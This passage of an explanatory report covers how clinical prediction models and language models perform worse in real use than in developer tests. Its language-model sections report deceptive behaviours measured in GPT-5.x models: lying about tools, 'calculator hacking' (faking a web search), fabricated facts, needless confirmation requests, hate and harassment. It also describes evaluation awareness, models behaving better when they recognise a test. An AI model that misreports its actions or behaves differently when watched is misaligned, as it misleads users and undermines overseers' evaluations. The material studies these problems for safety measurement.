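| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

All five pooled figures are below Epic's, but the gaps vary widely. The deterioration index performed nearly as well on average as Epic reported. So did a tool that predicts death in intensive care, with an AUC of 0.89 in its one outside study and 0.90 in Epic's figures.

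The averages hide large differences between hospitals. Nine of the 11 sepsis results come from one study of nine hospitals in the same network, and the other two come from Michigan over overlapping dates. The AUC at the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Patel and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for the pooled average, but the AUC at a tenth hospital in that network could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.82. As with the tumour images, performance at a new hospital is much less certain than the average.

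The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs had the most sepsis, at 12% of patients. Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the new version. The sepsis rate does not affect the AUC directly, but hospitals with more sepsis tend to have sicker patients overall, and septic patients are harder to pick out when most patients have abnormal test results.

Some of the low results in the table come from narrow groups of patients. The readmission tool's AUC of 0.51 was for 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital, and the mortality tool's two lowest results were for people with cancer. Ranking patients within a group at similar risk is harder than ranking a general population, so these results don't necessarily mean the tools work badly elsewhere.

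The larger of the two outside studies of missed-appointment prediction covered 92,457 patients and found an AUC of 0.58. Whether a patient missed an appointment is less open to dispute than whether a patient had sepsis, so an ambiguous outcome is a much less likely explanation for the drop from the developer's figure. The patients may still have differed, or the developer's figure may have been too high to begin with. Clinics may also have sent extra reminders to the patients they expected to miss appointments.

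### Separating the explanations

The gap between a developer's AUC and the one measured in use is the sum of several differences:

$$A_{\text{dev}} - A_{\text{live}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{dev}} - A_P)}_{\text{optimistic testing}} + \underbrace{(A_P - A'_P)}_{\text{outcome definition}} + \underbrace{(A'_P - A'_Q)}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{(A'_Q - A_{\text{live}})}_{\text{effect of use}}.$$

Here $A_P$ is the model's true AUC for the developer's patients and definition, $A'_P$ is the AUC for the same patients under the hospital's definition, and $A'_Q$ is the AUC for the hospital's patients if nobody acts on the scores. A field study usually measures only the total. Comparisons of sensitivity or of the share of correct alerts also depend on each hospital's threshold.

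For the old sepsis model, the total gap in AUC was 0.13 to 0.20. Changing which scores count changed the AUC by up to 0.40, and in one study the AUC varied by up to 0.18 across nine hospitals. The choice of scores could therefore explain the whole gap, and differences between hospitals could explain most or all of it. Separating the two effects would require applying Michigan's definition to the patients in Epic's original test.

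A rise in alerts is also ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The change in patients may have made the model less accurate, but many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because patients in the first wave were often very ill, and more than a quarter needed intensive care or died.

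The effect of using a model is hard to measure because it can raise or lower the model's measured performance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without alerts, and the model flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100.

| | Sepsis cases recorded | Flagged cases | Sensitivity | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the alerts | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40% |
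| Early treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | 70 | 30 | 43% | 20% |
| Alerts lead to 20 extra diagnoses | 120 | 80 | 67% | 53% |

The model makes the same predictions in all three rows. It looks worst when the alerts help patients most, because every case it helps prevent counts as a false alarm. The last row can happen because a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can turn a false alarm into a recorded case.

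Wong and colleagues acknowledge that such extra diagnoses could have inflated their results, but give two reasons to think the effect was small. Sepsis rates did not change significantly when the hospitals switched versions, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version. The lack of a significant change in rates is good evidence if alerts affect only the patients they flag, because extra diagnoses would then raise the rate. It is weaker evidence if staff also pay less attention to unflagged patients and order fewer cultures for them, since the rate could then stay the same while the model appeared to catch more of the cases. In the comparison between versions, staff could act only on the new version's alerts, which may also have favoured it.

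Running the model silently avoids this problem, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues did. The four health systems in the larger study could not do this because they relied on the alerts for patient care. The problem also matters less when a model detects something already present. The system's conclusions did not change the condition of the Thai patients' retinas, and specialists could diagnose them from the same photographs. When a model predicts a future event, a silent test measures how well it predicts what happens without its alerts. Testing whether the alerts benefit patients requires a separate trial.

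## Language models: release forecasts checked against real use

A hospital can run a new model silently for a few weeks before anyone relies on it. A chatbot developer can run a similar test without waiting, using recorded conversations with the previous version. But many published safety scores come from prompts that someone wrote or selected for testing, and these differ from what users type.

### Why test prompts differ from real ones

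Test sets differ from real use partly by design. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes two conflicting aims: a test set should mirror how people really ask, with messy phrasing and unclear intent, but it should also probe known weaknesses and include enough high-risk prompts for meaningful statistics. Its solution is to mix prompts from real users, experts and synthetic sources. The average score then depends on proportions the designers chose, which may not match those in deployment.

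Benchmark topics can differ from what users ask about, even when nobody is looking for failures. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations. The benchmarks focus on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, practical knowledge and structured explanations.

Taking prompts from real traffic doesn't solve the problem either. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set built from about 100,000 monthly requests to a company's internal language models. Most requests came from templates with a few details changed, so a random sample contained many near-duplicates. The table compares three ways of choosing prompts on two measures. The minimum of each measure is 0, which means identical prompts in the first column and an identical mix of applications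 in the second.

| How they chose prompts | Average difference between prompts | Distance from real traffic, by application |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.653 | 0.001 |
| Most different prompts first | 0.944 | 0.683 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.281 |

Tsymboi and colleagues developed the template method, which gives each template a share of the test set proportional to the square root of its number of requests. A template with 10,000 requests therefore gets ten times as many test cases as one with 100, although it is 100 times as common. The last column shows that this makes the test set somewhat less representative, although the team says it improves coverage without sacrificing representativeness. Because they know the request counts, they could correct an average score by weighting each test case by the square root of its template's count.

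### Benchmark prompts and ordinary chats

For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also compares pairs of prompts. Pairs of benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 when measured by their words and 0.19 when measured by meaning. Pairs of one benchmark prompt and one real chat query averaged 0.057 and 0.055 on the same measures. Benchmark prompts resembled one another a little over three times as much as they resembled real chats.

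The paper concludes only that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. Measuring how much they differ from real attacks would require a large public collection of such attacks. The author doesn't know of one and considers creating one a higher priority than building bigger benchmarks.

The ratio of three also partly reflects how narrow the benchmarks are. Two random chats, such as one about a recipe and one about a spreadsheet, may have as little in common as a chat and a benchmark prompt. The separation described earlier between the two sets of prompts is better evidence of a mismatch.

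Even a test with no harmful replies puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless we assume some link between test prompts and real ones.

### Prompts that change after training

Real prompts also change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Their framework, LENS, works as follows:

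1. Sort the English prompts by date, by type of user (how early they joined and how often they wrote) or by location.
2. Fine-tune a small language model on prompts and replies from one group.
3. Fine-tune a second copy, called the oracle, on data from the group that will supply the test prompts.
4. Give both models 100 test prompts, and have GPT-4o judge which reply is better.

They did this for 192 pairs of groups and three base models. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which scores similarity from 0 to 1. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

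| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The older model lost 54% of them, so the effect of time was modest, although both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap in time.

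The results for users and locations are much more striking than the result for time, but they are not directly comparable with it. In the tests over time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, including those the older model's data came from, but in the other tests the two models trained on separate groups. The oracle may also have had an unfair advantage from training on near-copies of the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the test prompts themselves out of its training data, but they noticed that heavy users often sent the same template repeatedly.

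MAUVE predicted the losses poorly. Of the three comparisons, MAUVE similarity was highest between user types and very low between locations, yet the loss rate for user types was almost as high as for locations.

Like some of the WILDS comparisons, LENS tests two models on the same shifted prompts, so it measures the performance lost by training on a different distribution, not the error in a held-out score. That error could be large or small in any of these tests.

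### Replaying conversations before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured that error for several of OpenAI's models. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
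2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real replies.

Here P is the distribution of conversation openings under the old model, and Q is the distribution under the new one. If P and Q are close, the forecast needs no reweighting. It also requires the model to behave in the simulation as it will in the real product.

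The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Neither the forecasts nor the checks covered business customers, API use or conversations with attached files. Another language model did the grading. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasting the direction of change

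OpenAI already tested its models on deliberately difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues checked which method better predicted whether the rates of nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and sexual content, would rise or fall at each of three releases.

| Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
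| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the larger changes, simulation correctly predicted every case that the difficult prompts did, plus five more. Three of those five were about extremism. None of the models produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, so that test predicted no change every time and could not have been right. The last row, calculated here from the published results, leaves out the extremism cases, and simulation is still ahead, but by two cases out of ten. The extremism results show that small fixed test sets can't detect a change in a behaviour they never trigger.

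Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one probably made it easier to forecast whether a behaviour would become more or less common. If the simulation underestimates a behaviour by half for both models, the forecast rates are wrong but the direction of change is right. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

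### Forecasting the rate

The rates were harder to predict. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and for GPT-5.4, a forecast that assumed every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

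| Behaviour | Forecast by simulation | Forecast of no change | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

Simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and a significance test did not show that it was more accurate (*p* = 0.66). The scoring rule measures how unlikely each forecast makes the observed number of cases, so a few common behaviours strongly affect the average. Simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts.

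Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11. But this comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is by definition off by at least that factor for all 11. Nobody knows which behaviours will change that much until after the release, either. For the nine that changed less, simulation had the smaller error in only three.

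The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far developers can rely on the method.

The comparison with the difficult prompts also depends on which forecasts are used. The researchers converted results on those prompts into a rate by fitting a two-parameter line to data from only three earlier models. OpenAI filed its first simulation forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

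| Forecasts | Behaviours on which simulation did better | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, still blind | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After correcting an error in the comparison | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The correction came after Williams and colleagues had seen the outcomes, so they do not treat the last result as confirmation. The first row reports the strictest test, which is inconclusive on its own.

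### Where the errors came from

After the release, the researchers could also replay openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations. This let them split each error in two. Let $R_{\text{old}}$ be the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's openings, $R_{\text{new}}$ the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's, and *r* the actual rate. Then

$$\frac{R_{\text{old}}}{r} = \frac{R_{\text{old}}}{R_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{new}}}{r}.$$

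The first factor on the right is the effect of the shift in prompts, because both of its rates use the same model and simulation. The second is the effect of the simulated environment, because both of its rates use openings from the same deployment.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the live product, a difference that reweighting the openings could not have corrected.

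This does not show that shifts in prompts are generally harmless, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 served the same product only a few months apart. The researchers warn against expecting the same result after a large change in a model's capabilities. Weekly misbehaviour rates also varied during a single model's deployment, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this variation. A forecast's accuracy can therefore depend on which fortnight it is checked against.

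Deployed use is harder to simulate faithfully when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and an unreleased model could do damage with access to live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a model as a judge to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

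By July 2026 OpenAI was using the method for a newer model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations reproduced its actual rates of disallowed content with a median error factor of 1.2. That figure includes only the error from the environment. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 before its release, but it then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the outcome. Developers can check a forecast only if they keep the measurement the same from one release to the next.

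### Older public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

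That penalty is surprisingly small for conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did.

An average error of 2.44 hides some much larger ones. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which included more models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. The errors were worst for six behaviours that involve tools or long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat. (Sheahan and Carroll describe those errors as about 37 times as large as the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for a set of eight behaviours that includes all six, so the two figures probably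 use different measures.)

Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge behaviours such as fabricating facts. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The effect was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. So for most of these behaviours, researchers can still get a rough estimate from a public test without seeing the reasoning.

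### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call the ability to do this evaluation awareness. Let $a_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the probability that the model behaves well on prompt *x* in a test, and $a_{\text{use}}(x)$ the probability in real use. With perfect weights, a reweighted test estimates

$$\sum_x q(x)\,a_{\text{test}}(x) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_x q(x)\,a_{\text{use}}(x).$$

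Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of risky requests in real use but to only 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, reweighting the prompts still gives an estimate of 1%. Reweighting also fails if the signs of a test are treated as part of the input, because the test set has no inputs without those signs and so the overlap condition does not hold.

Ordinary tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2.

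| Share of conversations | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Replayed conversations therefore look about as natural to the model as real ones, which is a strong reason to use them. The first row measures only how recognisable the tests are. The separate copy relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model whether something is a test does not show whether it recognised the test while answering.

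Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that responded to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these features may have other effects, so the result doesn't measure the gap between tests and real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models say they are being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

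The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and deployment in all six models it examined, but a model can represent that distinction without mentioning or acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), covering 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

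A model may respond to being tested even if it never mentions the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. The model still added the note more often in tests, by 7 percentage points, and the gap in a smaller model was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this behaviour into the models, the result shows that silent awareness is possible but does not show that it is common.

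### Rare failures

A simulation can only find failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a new behaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, so they could rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000.

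If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one. A service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily.

Ordinary benchmarks have much less power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful replies give a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harm, or about 1 in 174. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would produce no harmful replies on such a test 59% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes almost 3,000 prompts. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and they apply only to prompts like those in the test.

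Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which deliberately reintroduces importance weights, as in active testing. For example, say one conversation in 100,000 leads to a failure, and a classifier that takes little compute flags 0.1% of openings, which account for 90% of the failures. A random sample of 100,000 openings contains one failure on average, so the standard error is as large as the rate itself. If the developer instead draws half of the sample from the flagged openings, each flagged opening gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each of the others gets a weight of about 2, and the standard error falls to 45% of the rate.

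Almost all of the remaining noise comes from failures the classifier did not flag. A sample has only about a 5% chance of containing one, but a single unflagged failure would add 2 per 100,000 to an estimate that should be 1 per 100,000. Most samples contain none and give an estimate of about 0.9 per 100,000, with a calculated standard error of 0.04, which is again far too small. If the classifier flagged 99% of failures, the true standard error would be 15% of the rate.

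OpenAI has developed a tool called LASER that could help with the selection. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. To estimate a rate from these conversations, the developer also needs to know how likely each one was to be selected.

Failures can also be rare because the same prompt usually gets a safe reply and only occasionally a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers create an unsafe version of the model, sample its replies and reweight them to match the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling on a model's replies. P is the unsafe version's distribution over replies and Q is the original model's, so each reply's weight is again *q*/*p*.

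If the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million times and the unsafe version once in ten, a thousand replies from the unsafe version would include about 100 harmful ones. If the weights on those 100 were nearly equal, they would estimate the original model's rate with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Sampling the original directly would take about 110 million replies to reach the same precision. In practice the gain is smaller, because each weight is a product of one ratio for every word or word fragment in the reply, and such products can vary enormously. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can.

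In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They use signals from inside the model to identify unfinished replies that look more likely to end in the failure, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards them.

All of these methods need suitable prompts. If a new model can send payments and the old one could not, recorded conversations may contain no realistic requests to send a payment. Oversampling can make rare requests more common in a test, but not add requests that nobody has made.
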